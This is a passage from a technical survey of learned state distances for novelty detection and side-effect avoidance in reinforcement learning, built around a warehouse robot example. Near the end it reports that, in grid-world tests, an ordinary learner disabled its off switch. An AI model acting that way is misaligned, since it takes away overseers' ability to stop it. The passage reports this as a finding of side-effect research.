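$$\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\big[d_\theta(s,g)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_\theta(s,s') \le 1 \ \text{ for every recorded step } s \to s'$$

The objective pushes all pairs of states apart, while the constraint keeps recorded neighbors close together. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects connected by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far they can go. The triangle inequality caps the distance from $s$ to $g$ at the length of the shortest path, and the maximization raises it to that length. With a flexible enough network and enough data, the learned distance is exactly the smallest number of steps from $s$ to $g$.

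This guarantee assumes that transitions are deterministic. If a jump across a gap succeeds once in 100 attempts and the recordings contain one success, the constraint puts the far side one step away. The successor distance would account for the failures.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, using recordings of random driving. It scored an average of 85.55 over nine goals, where 100 is the score of an agent with complete knowledge of the dynamics. Replacing the quasimetric with a symmetric distance lowered the score to 73.27, although the two did equally well when the only goal was the hilltop. An agent that planned perfectly but used only the recorded transitions scored 75.89. The network had therefore inferred useful connections that were not in the recordings, which helps with control but may be risky for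 detecting where an agent's data end.

Later work on learning such distances includes *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) and *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025).

### One step down, 40 steps back

Suppose the warehouse robot has data only on the upper floor, which ends at a ledge. The robot can drop to the lower floor in one step, but getting back by the stairs takes 40 steps. A novelty score can use the distance from the nearest stored state to the new state, the distance from the new state back to the nearest stored state, or the average of the two. The table gives all three for the lower floor and for three other new places.

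| New place | Steps from the data | Steps back to the data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next aisle | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Floor below the ledge | 1 | 40 | 20.5 |
| Gallery with stairs up and a slide down | 40 | 1 | 20.5 |
| Pit with no way out | 1 | infinite | infinite |

When steps are counted from the data, the pit and the lower floor are the most familiar places in the table. The same problem arises with every hazard the robot can enter directly. Each step the robot can take reliably leads to a state one step away, so by the triangle inequality it raises the score by at most 1. The robot's first state outside the data therefore scores at most 1, whatever the robot has driven into. With a threshold of 5 steps, it would get no alarm before its sixth step outside the data.

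The distance back measures how hard it is to recover, and it can jump from 0 to 40 in a single step. Some penalties on side effects use the same idea. The average also rises sharply at the ledge, but it does not distinguish the lower floor from the gallery, which the robot can leave in one step.

The two directions also give different guarantees about value. Assume that rewards are never negative and that the distance uses the same discount as the value. From a new state $s$, the agent can return to a stored state $x$ and act optimally from there. From $x$ it can likewise go to $s$. Therefore

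$$V^*(s) \ge e^{-d_{\text{SD}}(s,x)}\, V^*(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad V^*(x) \ge e^{-d_{\text{SD}}(x,s)}\, V^*(s)$$

The distance back limits how much worse the new state can be than the familiar one, while the distance from the data limits only how much better it can be. If the edge of the ledge is worth 5 and the discount is 0.9, the lower floor is worth at most about 5.6, because it is one step down from the edge. The 40 steps back guarantee only that it is worth at least 0.07. If the way back also took one step, the floor would be worth at least 4.5.

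These limits are weaker when rewards can be negative. If a single step can have a reward of −50, a place one step from the edge in both directions could have a value as low as −45.5. An icy patch that the robot can enter in one step and leave in another counts as familiar in both directions, even if braking there ends in a crash. Because the distance ignores rewards, it applies to any task, but it doesn't reflect whether a step is harmful.

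The successor distance also treats some risky returns as easy. If the robot gets back from a place in one step half the time and otherwise breaks down for good, the distance back is about 7.6 steps, which is less than for a place with a safe eight-step route. To judge recovery, the agent would also need to know the chance of never returning.

Savinov and colleagues describe their comparator once as checking whether the agent can reach the current observation from memory, and once as checking the reverse. Their training pairs ignore the order anyway, so the comparator does not specifically measure either direction. A recorded fall from an edge would label the edge and the lower floor as close, while a recorded climb back would label them as far apart, so the comparator's output would depend on the mix of falls and climbs in the training data.

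### Episodic Novelty through Temporal Distance

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, use the successor distance as an exploration bonus. They are interested in environments that change from one episode to the next, such as randomly generated mazes, where experience from earlier episodes reveals little about which places are new. Their method, ETD, gives the agent a bonus at every step equal to

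$$b(s_t) = \min_{k < t}\, d(s_k, s_t)$$

This is the novelty score with the current episode as the dataset and distance measured from the episode's states to the new state. The distance depends on the current policy, so the agent relearns it as the policy changes. To learn the distance, the method pairs each state with one a random number of steps later and contrasts these pairs with mismatched ones. It scores a pair $(x,y)$ as $c(y) - d(x,y)$, where $c$ is an extra network that accounts for how common $y$ is. The bonus uses only $d$.

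Jiang and colleagues first compared three learned distances in a spiral maze, using 100 random recordings of 50 steps each. The temporal distance closely followed the true path length. Savinov and colleagues' classifier recognized nearby states but could not rank distant ones by distance. Distances between embeddings from an inverse dynamics model varied unevenly along the path.

The main tests used eight tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent must find keys, open doors and move obstacles before it earns any reward. The baselines included Savinov and colleagues' method, a simple count of visits within the episode and five other exploration bonuses:

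- RND, which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network.
- NovelD, which rewards increases in that error on the first visit to a state in an episode.
- NGU and E3B, which compare embeddings from an inverse dynamics model.
- DEIR, which trains a network to recognize real transitions.

ETD learned fastest across five random seeds. On the hardest task, a full maze with hidden keys and blocked doors, it came close to the best possible performance within 20 million steps, while NovelD, the strongest baseline, needed about twice as many. Jiang and colleagues tuned their method partly on the tasks they report, but they also tuned the baselines.

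With random noise added to every observation, so that no two were identical, NovelD failed completely because its visit counts became meaningless. E3B and DEIR still worked reasonably well, and ETD did better than both. ETD also matched or beat the baselines on images from 3D mazes and the survival game Crafter, and it improved on learning without a bonus in three control tasks with sparse rewards. Tests on robot arms and a running robot were uninformative because agents without a bonus already did well.

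Several variations show which parts of the method mattered:

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from an inverse dynamics model or from a network that recognizes real transitions | Little difference on a simpler key-and-door task, worse on an obstructed maze |
| 10th-nearest neighbor, 10% quantile or average of the 10 nearest instead of the minimum | Worse |
| Symmetric distance instead of a quasimetric | Nearly identical |
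| Cosine similarity to score pairs | Poor at telling distant states apart |
| Quasimetric without the extra network $c$ | Less accurate distances |

Direction can still matter at a ledge, despite the result for the symmetric distance. Jiang and colleagues point out that most transitions in these environments are more symmetric than not, since an agent that walks into a room can usually walk out again. In MountainCar, where gravity makes the two directions very different, using a symmetric distance hurt performance.

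The experiments also provide little evidence about thresholds, because Jiang and colleagues rescaled the bonuses by their mean and standard deviation during training. A change in the distance's scale does little harm to exploration if the distance still ranks states correctly, but it would make a fixed threshold unreliable.

More recent exploration methods have moved away from this form of novelty score. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) drop the quasimetric and the memory, and reward an agent when its current state and action give little information about where it will be later. They note that this reward favors states that are far away in time but already visited over states the agent has never visited. A high reward therefore does not mean that the agent lacks data about a state.

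*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) chooses exploration goals by multiplying novelty by reachability. With an exact count $n_g$ of visits to goal $g$, the score under the agent's policy is $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{H(s,g)}]/n_g$, or $e^{-d(s,g)}/n_g$ in terms of the successor distance. Unreachable goals score zero, so the agent doesn't waste time on them. But among equally rare goals, the score is highest for the one quickest to reach, and it ignores the way back. After one visit each, the floor below the ledge would score 0.9 and the gallery only about 0.015.

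### What the distances still depend on

All the learned distances come from observed paths. Savinov and colleagues trained a comparator in a single room with unchanging walls and used it in mazes with varied walls. The agents then covered an area of 43, compared with 191 without a bonus. Comparators trained in two environments more similar to the mazes gave 320 and 376.

The distance back from a new state is especially hard to learn, since the agent has no recorded steps out of it. Quasimetric reinforcement learning can help, because it pushes states apart unless recorded steps connect them. But networks also generalize. If the robot could reverse every step it took on the upper floor, its network may predict that it can reverse the drop too, and give a distance back of 1 instead of 40. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026) warns that small errors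 about single steps can grow into large errors in value when the horizon is long or the goal is hard to reach, as in a long climb back.

The learned distance also depends on the policy that collected the data. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that contrastive learning recovers the distance under the recorded behavior, not the optimal distance. If the recorded robot wandered for 400 steps before it found the stairs, the learned distance back would be closer to 400 than to 40. A distance tied to one policy is never smaller than the optimal distance, so the lower limit on the new state's value still holds, though it is looser.

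In the other direction, a careful policy can make a hazard seem far away. If the recorded robot slipped off the ledge on one pass in 100 and otherwise drove away and never returned, the distance from the edge to the lower floor is about 45 steps at a discount of 0.9, although a robot that chose to drop would need only one. The lower floor therefore looks novel, which is correct. But a new policy that drives off the edge more often would shrink the distance and make the lower floor look more familiar, even though the way back is no shorter.

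Changes that the robot cannot affect are another source of error. If all the recordings were made in the morning, an aisle at night is thousands of steps from the same aisle in the recordings, because the robot can only get there by waiting. The same aisle with new wallpaper is even farther away, since no recorded path leads from the old wallpaper to the new. An exact temporal distance would therefore cause a false alarm in both cases. The noise in the experiments was easier to handle because it changed constantly during training, so the networks could learn to ignore it when estimating the number of steps between two observations.

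A network can ignore the wallpaper if its encoder drops it, but the encoder may also drop the ice. A learned temporal distance therefore depends on how the agent represents states. Jiang and colleagues describe temporal distance as independent of the representation, but that is true only of the exact distance. *Hitting Time Isomorphism* acknowledges that its method cannot handle tasks that depend on goal features missing from the encoding. If the encoder drops the ice, the learned distance between two states that differ only in the ice is zero in both directions, however many steps the robot would need to recover from a skid.

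## What is lost when a representation keeps only what the agent can control?

For a distance to ignore wallpaper, the encoder behind it has to drop the wallpaper and keep the robot's position. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained an encoder of this kind without rewards or labels. It embeds two consecutive observations, and a second network predicts from the two embeddings which action the agent took in between. With $\phi$ for the encoder, the pair of networks minimizes

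$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(a_t \mid \phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+1}))\big]$$

If the shelves in the second image have shifted to the left, the robot probably turned right. The wallpaper's pattern adds no further information about the turn, so training does not reward the encoder for representing it.

Pathak and colleagues sort what an agent sees into three groups: things it can control, things it cannot control but that can affect it, and things it neither controls nor is affected by, such as leaves in the wind. They want the features to keep the first two. Their example of the second group is a vehicle driven by someone else, which for the warehouse robot would be a forklift. But the objective only rewards predicting the agent's action, and it is not obvious that features learned this way will include the forklift.

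A representation that keeps only what the agent can control removes noise. Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view in a 3D maze with white noise. An agent given a bonus for errors in predicting its next embedding still learned to reach the goal every time, while one that predicted pixels did much worse. The bonus measures prediction error, though, so the test is weak evidence about distances between embeddings.

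### Never Give Up

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, used the same features in a nearest-neighbor novelty score. Their agent stores the embedding of every observation in the current episode and earns a bonus for being far from the $k$ nearest ones, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$:

$$b(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} K_i} + 0.001}, \qquad K_i = \frac{0.001}{\|\phi(x)-\phi_i\|^2 / d_m^2 + 0.001}$$

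Here $d_m^2$ is a running average of the squared distance to the $k$-th neighbor. The sum of the $K_i$ approximately counts earlier visits, since an exact repeat adds 1 and a distant state adds almost nothing. With one neighbor, the bonus is about 1 for an exact repeat and about 31 for a state at distance $d_m$. A second factor, which depends on how familiar the observation is from earlier episodes, can multiply the bonus by up to 5.

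Dividing by $d_m$ lets the same settings work across many games, but it would be poorly suited to an alarm. If the robot drives into a region where states are all far from each other, $d_m$ grows and the bonus shrinks.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the features in randomly generated mazes where every piece of wall changed color at every step, so the agent almost never saw the same image twice. With the trained features, the agent learned to follow each branch to the end before turning back. With features from an untrained network, it learned to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode. But it did not explore, because moving back and forth between two squares was enough to produce new embeddings. The full agent was the first to get a positive score in the video game *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-crafted features, averaging 8,400 points.

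Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues motivate the features with the example of an agent in a busy city, where pedestrians and vehicles would make every moment look new even if the agent did nothing. They want the bonus to ignore this variation. Pathak and colleagues want the features to include vehicles that can affect the agent, but both groups train the encoder the same way.

### Why uncontrollable factors drop out

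In the exogenous block MDP, an observation reveals a controlled part $s$ and an exogenous part $\xi$, which evolve separately. Let $\pi(a \mid s, \xi)$ be the policy that collected the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent took action $a$ between two observations is

$$P(a \mid s,\xi,s',\xi') = \frac{\pi(a \mid s,\xi)\, P(s' \mid s,a)\, P(\xi' \mid \xi)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s,\xi)\, P(s' \mid s,b)\, P(\xi' \mid \xi)}$$

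The factor $P(\xi' \mid \xi)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. If the policy also ignores $\xi$, what remains is

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,b)}$$

An encoder that drops $\xi$ can therefore predict the action as well as one that keeps it. Forcing the encoder to drop $\xi$ also requires some pressure toward small representations, such as a penalty or a limit on how much the embedding can hold.

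The argument fails when the data come from a policy that reacts to $\xi$. Suppose the robot's human drivers braked 90% of the time when they saw a forklift and 10% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that the camera takes pictures so quickly that braking makes no visible difference between consecutive pictures. Then $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the same for both actions, and the formula reduces to $\pi(a \mid s,\xi)$. An encoder that keeps the forklift therefore predicts the action better than one that discards it.

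This failure is useful here because the forklift matters. But if the drivers also slowed down in the newly decorated wing, the encoder would keep information about the wallpaper for the same reason and cause false alarms. When the two pictures are enough to identify the action, the drivers' reaction doesn't affect one-step prediction.

Efroni and colleagues prove that the controlled and exogenous parts of the state stay independent if the policy depends only on the controlled part, and that they can become dependent otherwise. Fixed action sequences and uniformly random actions always preserve this independence, but they would be dangerous in a warehouse with forklifts. A careful driver there reacts to traffic, which is exogenous, so data from careful driving do not meet the theory's condition.

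### Predicting across several steps

A one-step inverse model can also lose parts of the state that the agent does control. Suppose the robot can reach loading bay 1 only from the north corridor and bay 2 only from the south corridor. No single place leads to both bays in one step, so telling them apart never helps predict the last action, and the encoder may merge them. Efroni and colleagues show that this can happen even when the environment is deterministic and every episode starts in the same state.

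An alternative, Predictive Path Elimination, predicts the whole sequence of actions that led to an observation. It extends each known path by every possible action, follows randomly chosen paths from the resulting set, and trains a classifier to tell from the final observation which path the agent took. If the classifier can't distinguish two paths, they lead to the same controlled state, and the method discards one of them. When the controlled dynamics are nearly deterministic, the number of episodes the method needs grows with the number of controlled states but doesn't depend on the number of exogenous states.

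Efroni and colleagues tested their method on a "combination lock", in which the agent must choose correctly among 10 actions at every step while random bits change in the background. Their method solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. A standard agent with an exploration bonus solved only the 5- and 10-step locks, and one-step inverse dynamics and learned bisimulation solved none. Learned bisimulation failed because it has no signal for telling states apart before the first reward.

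*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* introduced a version that is easier to use with neural networks, called AC-State. It predicts only the first action on the way from one observation to another $k$ steps later:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{k,t}\big[-\log p(a_t \mid \phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+k}), k)\big], \qquad k \in \{1,\dots,K\}$$

AC-State searches for the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those that minimize this loss. In practice, it compresses the embedding and rounds it to one of a finite list of codes. With two steps, the encoder no longer merges the loading bays, provided the robot can reach both from the same junction by first turning north or south.

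The paper proves that the controlled state is the coarsest grouping of observations that still allows the best possible predictions. The proof assumes that

- the controlled part has finitely many states and deterministic transitions,
- the agent can get from any controlled state to any other within $D$ steps, and
- the data cover all controlled states and actions, under a policy that ignores the exogenous part.

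The second condition rules out permanent damage. A robot that can break down for good, or get stuck, is outside the theorem.

The experiments fit these conditions well. A robot arm moved among nine positions for six hours while a television played, lights flashed and people walked past. From 14,000 pictures, AC-State recovered the nine positions perfectly, whereas a one-step inverse model merged three of them. In a simulation with nine agents in nine separate mazes, 3,000 samples were enough to recover one agent's position almost perfectly and discard the other eight agents' positions. Those eight could never touch it, so the test does not cover cases where something the agent can't control gets in its way, such as a forklift in a robot's path.

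### Counterexamples to multi-step prediction

*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) identifies two mistakes in the theory of AC-State. The original proof assumes that $K = D$ steps are enough, but a graph with four states is a counterexample. The graph could describe a robot that leaves its charger on one of two one-way loops. The long loop passes stops $b$ and $c$, and the short loop passes only $d$. The robot has a choice only at the charger, and it can get from any place to any other within three steps, so $D = 3$.

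Starting from the charger, the robot can be at $c$ after two steps and at $d$ after one or three, so no single value of $k$ up to 3 can lead to both. Since the network receives $k$ as an input, it doesn't need to distinguish the two stops, and the smallest encoder merges them. The difference first helps at four steps, when the robot is at $d$ if it took the long loop first and at $c$ if it took the short one first. If $c$ is next to an open stairwell and $d$ isn't, an encoder trained with $K = 3$ can put them at distance zero anyway.

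Levine and colleagues prove that if any finite number of steps suffices, $2D^2 + D$ steps do. This bound is 21 for this graph and 820 for a warehouse with $D = 20$. It can't be improved by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Long horizons are also hard to learn from, because the first of 820 random actions usually has almost no effect on where the robot ends up.

The other mistake occurs when the dynamics are periodic, and no number of steps is enough to avoid it. If both loops have two stops, the robot always returns to the charger after three steps. The number of steps then determines which stop on a loop the robot has reached, so the encoder only needs to record the loop. It merges the two stops of each loop, although the first leads to the second and the second leads to the charger.

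The remedy, called ACDF, adds a second loss. The encoder must also make its own next output predictable from the current output and the action:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log g(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid \phi(x_t), a_t)\big]$$

This separates the merged stops, because their next outputs differ. Levine and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and at least $2D^2+D$ steps, every encoder that minimizes the combined loss keeps enough information to predict the controlled dynamics, and that the smallest such encoder gives a minimal set of controlled states.

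### Action-bisimulation

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, avoid choosing a number of steps. They first train a one-step inverse model with a penalty on the size of its embedding $\psi$, then use differences in $\psi$ where the bisimulation metric uses differences in reward:

$$d(x,y) = (1-c)\,\|\psi(x)-\psi(y)\|_1 + c\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid x,a),\, P(\cdot \mid y,a)\big)\big]$$

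The average is over uniformly random actions, and $c < 1$ sets the weight of later differences. As with bisimulation, exactly one distance satisfies the equation. A second encoder learns embeddings whose spacing matches that distance.

The one-step features register a wall only when the robot is right next to it. The recursion carries the difference back to earlier states, but averaging over random actions weakens it quickly. Suppose there are four actions, $c = 0.99$, and the robot would be next to a wall after three moves straight ahead. Through the direct route, that wall gets only $0.99^3/4^3$, or about 1.5%, of the weight of a wall beside the robot. If the metric used the worst action instead of the average, it would get 97%. A novelty score based on action-bisimulation may therefore respond late to a distant obstacle.

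Rudolph and colleagues trained the encoders on random actions without rewards. They then used the trained encoders as the starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning in a grid with random obstacles, a maze for a rolling point mass, and a simulator of real houses. The comparison included ACRO, a multi-step inverse method that Islam and colleagues introduced in 2022 for fixed datasets. Higher final scores are better.

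| Pretraining | Grid | Point mass | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-bisimulation | −14.3 | −30.8 | 0.775 |
| One-step inverse model | −12.6 | −29.7 | 0.772 |
| ACRO | −49.4 | −127.9 | 0.737 |
| None | −14.5 | −128.4 | 0.728 |

Action-bisimulation learned fastest over five random seeds, but the one-step model eventually performed about as well. The advantage grew when video clips played behind the point-mass maze. There, Rudolph and colleagues found that action-bisimulation grouped states with similar agent positions and nearby obstacles, while ACRO grouped states with similar backgrounds. In theory, a multi-step inverse model should ignore the background, since the data came from random actions. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that the strong correlation between successive video frames caused ACRO to encode it. The cancellation in Bayes' rule applies to the best possible predictor, and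 a trained network can fall well short of it.

### The forklift

Suppose the robot will deliver its parcel on its third action, so its state is worth 8.1 as before. A second state is the same except that a forklift is approaching the crossing and will hit the robot on its second action. The collision gives a reward of −50 and ends the trip, so this state is worth $0.9 \times (-50) = -45$. The values differ by 53.1.

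If the forklift keeps to its route and the collision affects only the reward, the forklift is exogenous. An exact control-based distance between the two states is then zero, so they have the same novelty score whatever the data contain. The recovery theorem for AC-State makes no assumption about rewards, so a reward of −50 doesn't violate its conditions. When those conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that the encoder discards the forklift. The further claim that the recovered state is all an agent needs to act well does depend on an assumption about rewards, and that claim is false here.

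Efroni and colleagues allow rewards that depend on exogenous factors. In that case, their agent uses a separate algorithm to learn its final policy from the full observations, so it can still learn to avoid the forklift. But a distance on the recovered states would still not account for the forklift.

The representation can still include the forklift if the forklift changes what the robot's actions do. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* counts an obstacle that blocks a robot arm as part of the controlled state. Suppose the robot drives forward or brakes with equal probability. On a clear path, a robot that hasn't moved must have braked. If a forklift is in the way, the robot is equally likely to have tried to drive, so the probability that it braked drops from 1 to one half. The encoder has to keep the forklift for both predictions to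 be right. The obstacles in Rudolph and colleagues' grid worked this way, and adding one next to the agent changed the one-step embedding.

A crash may be less effective than a block at making the representation keep the forklift. If driving forward leaves the robot on its side and braking leaves it upright, the action can be inferred from the robot's posture alone, and the forklift adds nothing to the prediction. Minimizing the forward loss in ACDF does require information about the forklift, because the forklift determines whether the next output is "on its side" or "one meter ahead". The exact action-bisimulation distance also becomes positive for the same reason. The learned version is less certain to register the forklift, because its forward model predicts from the current embedding and can't predict the crash if that embedding has already lost the forklift. All of these methods also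 need blocks or crashes in the data, and a careful driver may never have recorded one.

The theorems also don't cover most forklifts that affect the robot's movement. If a forklift circles on a fixed timetable and sometimes blocks the path, its position belongs to the controlled part of the state and the dynamics are periodic, so ACDF has a guarantee but AC-State does not. Neither guarantee applies if the forklift arrives at random, because the controlled dynamics are then no longer deterministic, or if a collision permanently wrecks the robot.

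The more direct solution is to put rewards back into the distance, as the exploration bonus LIBERTY does by combining inverse dynamics with a bisimulation metric. Rudolph and colleagues suggest adding reward-based features to the control-based ones. In their experiments, they kept updating the encoder once the agent started to receive rewards. In the grid environment, they also fixed the goal at the center of the image, because the agent can't control the goal and the pretrained encoder would have discarded its location.

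### Objects the robot can move

Inverse models may also drop things that the agent does control. Rudolph and colleagues give the example of a screen with a small display in the corner that shows the agent's last action. An encoder can predict the action perfectly from this display alone, so it can ignore everything else, including where the agent is.

A representation trained to identify the robot's action from one step to the next can omit even objects that the robot moves. When a robot pushes a light crate of glassware along the floor, its wheels and position already reveal that it drove forward, so the crate's position adds nothing to the one-step prediction. A penalty on the size of the embedding then favors leaving the crate out. Two states that differ only in whether the crate stands safely by the wall or in the middle of the forklift's route are at distance zero. Action-bisimulation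 starts from the same one-step features, so it detects the crate only through later effects on the robot, for example if the crate jams against a shelf and stops it. For this reason, Rudolph and colleagues expect their method to have difficulty with tasks in which a robot handles objects.

Predicting the first of two actions from the states before and after both can recover the crate's position. A robot with the crate directly ahead may drive forward and then back, or back and then forward. Both sequences return it to the same place, but only the first moves the crate, so the crate's final position reveals the first action. Learning this requires recordings in which the robot pushes the crate and comes back. The recovery theorem also requires that the robot can undo the push, which it can't do once the crate is in a corner.

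## Which false alarms do task-relevant distances remove, and which side effects do they miss?

A control-based distance can miss a forklift that is about to hit the robot, because the robot doesn't control the forklift. A bisimulation metric registers the forklift because it affects the reward, but leaves out anything that never does, including things the robot can break. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts features by both whether the agent controls them and whether they affect the reward, which makes it easier to see what each distance misses.

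### Control and reward

Their example is a person who opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible. The curtain is controllable and affects the reward, which is the sunlight. Opening it scares away a bird, so the bird is controllable too, but it doesn't affect the sunlight. The weather affects the sunlight, but nobody controls it. A distant plane neither responds to the person's actions nor affects the light. The best plan is to open the curtain whatever the bird, the weather and the plane do.

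In the warehouse, the parcel corresponds to the curtain, the forklift to the weather, and the wallpaper to the plane. A vase in the corridor corresponds to the bird if the reward counts only deliveries and collisions with shelves and vehicles.

Wang and colleagues state when an agent can drop a feature and still act optimally. To be dropped, an uncontrollable feature must evolve on its own, not influence the controllable part, and affect the reward only by adding to or subtracting from it, so the agent can't drop the forklift. (Strictly, the weather also fails this test, because an open curtain lets in more light on a sunny day, but opening the curtain is still best.) The agent can drop a controllable feature, such as the bird, if neither the reward nor any other feature depends on it, even if it reacts to everything else in the scene.

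A feature can affect a state's value without affecting the best action. For example, a storm might lower every policy's return by the same amount. A bisimulation metric keeps the storm because it keeps everything that affects the reward, whether or not the agent can control it. A Denoised MDP drops the storm, and *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) criticizes the method for overlooking uncontrollable factors that might influence the reward.

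The version of the method in Wang and colleagues' main experiments removes only what the agent can't control, so it would keep the vase. Another version also removes controllable features that don't affect the reward, but it took longer to train and sometimes performed worse. In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) used a world model, a network that predicts future observations, and divided its representation into all four groups. They found that changes such as a new background stayed out of the groups tied to reward. Since the model doesn't discard the other groups, an agent could in principle compute a separate novelty score for each group.

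### Wallpaper, vase and forklift

The table compares a stored state with a new state that differs in one respect: the wallpaper is new, a vase that was intact is broken, or a forklift is approaching and will hit the robot if it keeps driving. The entries describe exact distances, except that raw features are pixels and the inverse dynamics row assumes a one-step model trained on data from a policy that ignores wallpaper and traffic.

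| Distance | New wallpaper | Broken vase | Approaching forklift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | Large, because it fills much of the image | Small, because it covers few pixels | Small until the forklift is close |
| Bisimulation | Zero, because no reward depends on it | Zero, because no reward depends on it | Large, because driving on leads to a crash |
| Policy similarity | Zero, because the best actions are the same | Zero, because the best actions are the same | Positive if the best driver brakes, otherwise zero |
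| Temporal | Infinite if driving never leads from the old wallpaper to the new | One step to break the vase, infinite to restore it | The wait until the forklift gets there, whatever the danger |
| Inverse dynamics | Zero, because it doesn't help identify the action | Zero if the robot's movement already reveals the action | Zero unless it changes how the robot moves |

None of the five distances gives the desired pattern of zero for the wallpaper and a large value for both the vase and the forklift. The temporal distance back to the data does best on the vase but causes the worst false alarm on the wallpaper.

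### Why bisimulation treats the vase like wallpaper

Write the full state as $(s, w, v)$, where $w$ is the wallpaper, $v$ is the condition of the vase and $s$ is everything else. Suppose that the reward depends only on $s$ and the action, and so do the probabilities of the next $s'$. Now compute the bisimulation metric by iteration, starting from zero for all pairs. Two states with the same $s$ earn the same reward for every action, so their distance is still zero after one round. In each later round, a transport plan can pair next states that share the same $s'$, which costs nothing. In the limit,

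$$d\big((s,w,v),\,(s,w',v')\big) = 0$$

The proof doesn't use the fact that the robot's actions may affect the vase but not the wallpaper, so the property that removes the false alarm about the wallpaper also removes the warning about the vase. Changing the threshold or the weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ can't separate the two cases.

If the robot can drive through a vase without slowing down, a corridor with an intact vase in the robot's path is at distance zero from an empty corridor, so the metric also gives no warning before the damage. The distance would be positive if the broken pieces could puncture a tire and delay later deliveries.

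### How a feature can wrongly look irrelevant

The reward may omit something people care about, such as scratches on the shelves or a broken vase. Every recording of a broken vase then shows no penalty, so collecting more of them won't correct the omission. Similarly, an agent that uses software can pass the task's own test and still cause irreversible effects outside the task. Lia and Dipta (2026) check for these effects separately in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), work on side effects in language-model agents has mostly dealt with evaluation.

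A reward that suits the current task can also leave out things that matter for later ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do other things later in the same environment. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), learned bisimulation features became much less sensitive to $y$ when a goal that depended on two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, was replaced by one that depended only on $x$. A distance on the new features would change little when $y$ changed, even if the next task depended on $y$.

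Finally, a feature may matter only in situations the agent hasn't encountered. Suppose a lamp above a fire door changes from green to red when the door is locked, and the robot has never had to use that door. The exact bisimulation metric separates the red and green states if some sequence of rewarded actions leads through the door. A learned metric may not, because no recorded reward depended on the lamp. Unlike in the case of the forgotten vase, the reward here is correct, and suitable data would fix the distance.

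This distinction affects which remedies can work. In inverse reward design, an agent considers other rewards that agree with the given one in the training environment, which can make it cautious in new states. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out that this method assumes the reward is correct for the training environment. It can therefore help with the lamp, but not with a vase that was in the training environment and that the designers forgot.

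### Using several rewards

One remedy is to compute a bisimulation distance for each of several rewards and take the largest. If one of the rewards is higher when vases are intact, a broken vase is no longer at distance zero from an intact one. The combined distance also bounds the difference in optimal value under every reward in the set. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops a related idea, a single metric on state-goal pairs that bounds how much a policy's value can differ between two such pairs.

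The rewards are hard to choose. If the set includes a reward for every possible goal state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, any two different states are at least 1 apart, because one of the rewards is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The false alarm at the wallpaper then returns. A smaller set has to include rewards that depend on the vase and leave out those that depend on the wallpaper, but designers who think of the vase could penalize breaking it in the original reward.

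Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found that the extra rewards don't need to mention vases if the agent uses them differently. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary rewards:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the best average return under auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The agent maximizes its ordinary reward minus $\lambda$ times a rescaled version of the penalty. Turner and colleagues describe the penalty as a distance in an embedding with one coordinate for each auxiliary value. Their intuition is that serious damage affects many goals at once. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and damaged factory equipment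 with every product it could have made.

They tested the method in five small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary rewards. An ordinary learner irreversibly pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. An agent with the full method avoided these side effects and passed the other two tests. Five random rewards were enough for good results, although the default was 30. However, the agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its environment, and a version without a model failed the off-switch test. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later showed that a single random reward can prevent many side effects in a more complicated setting.

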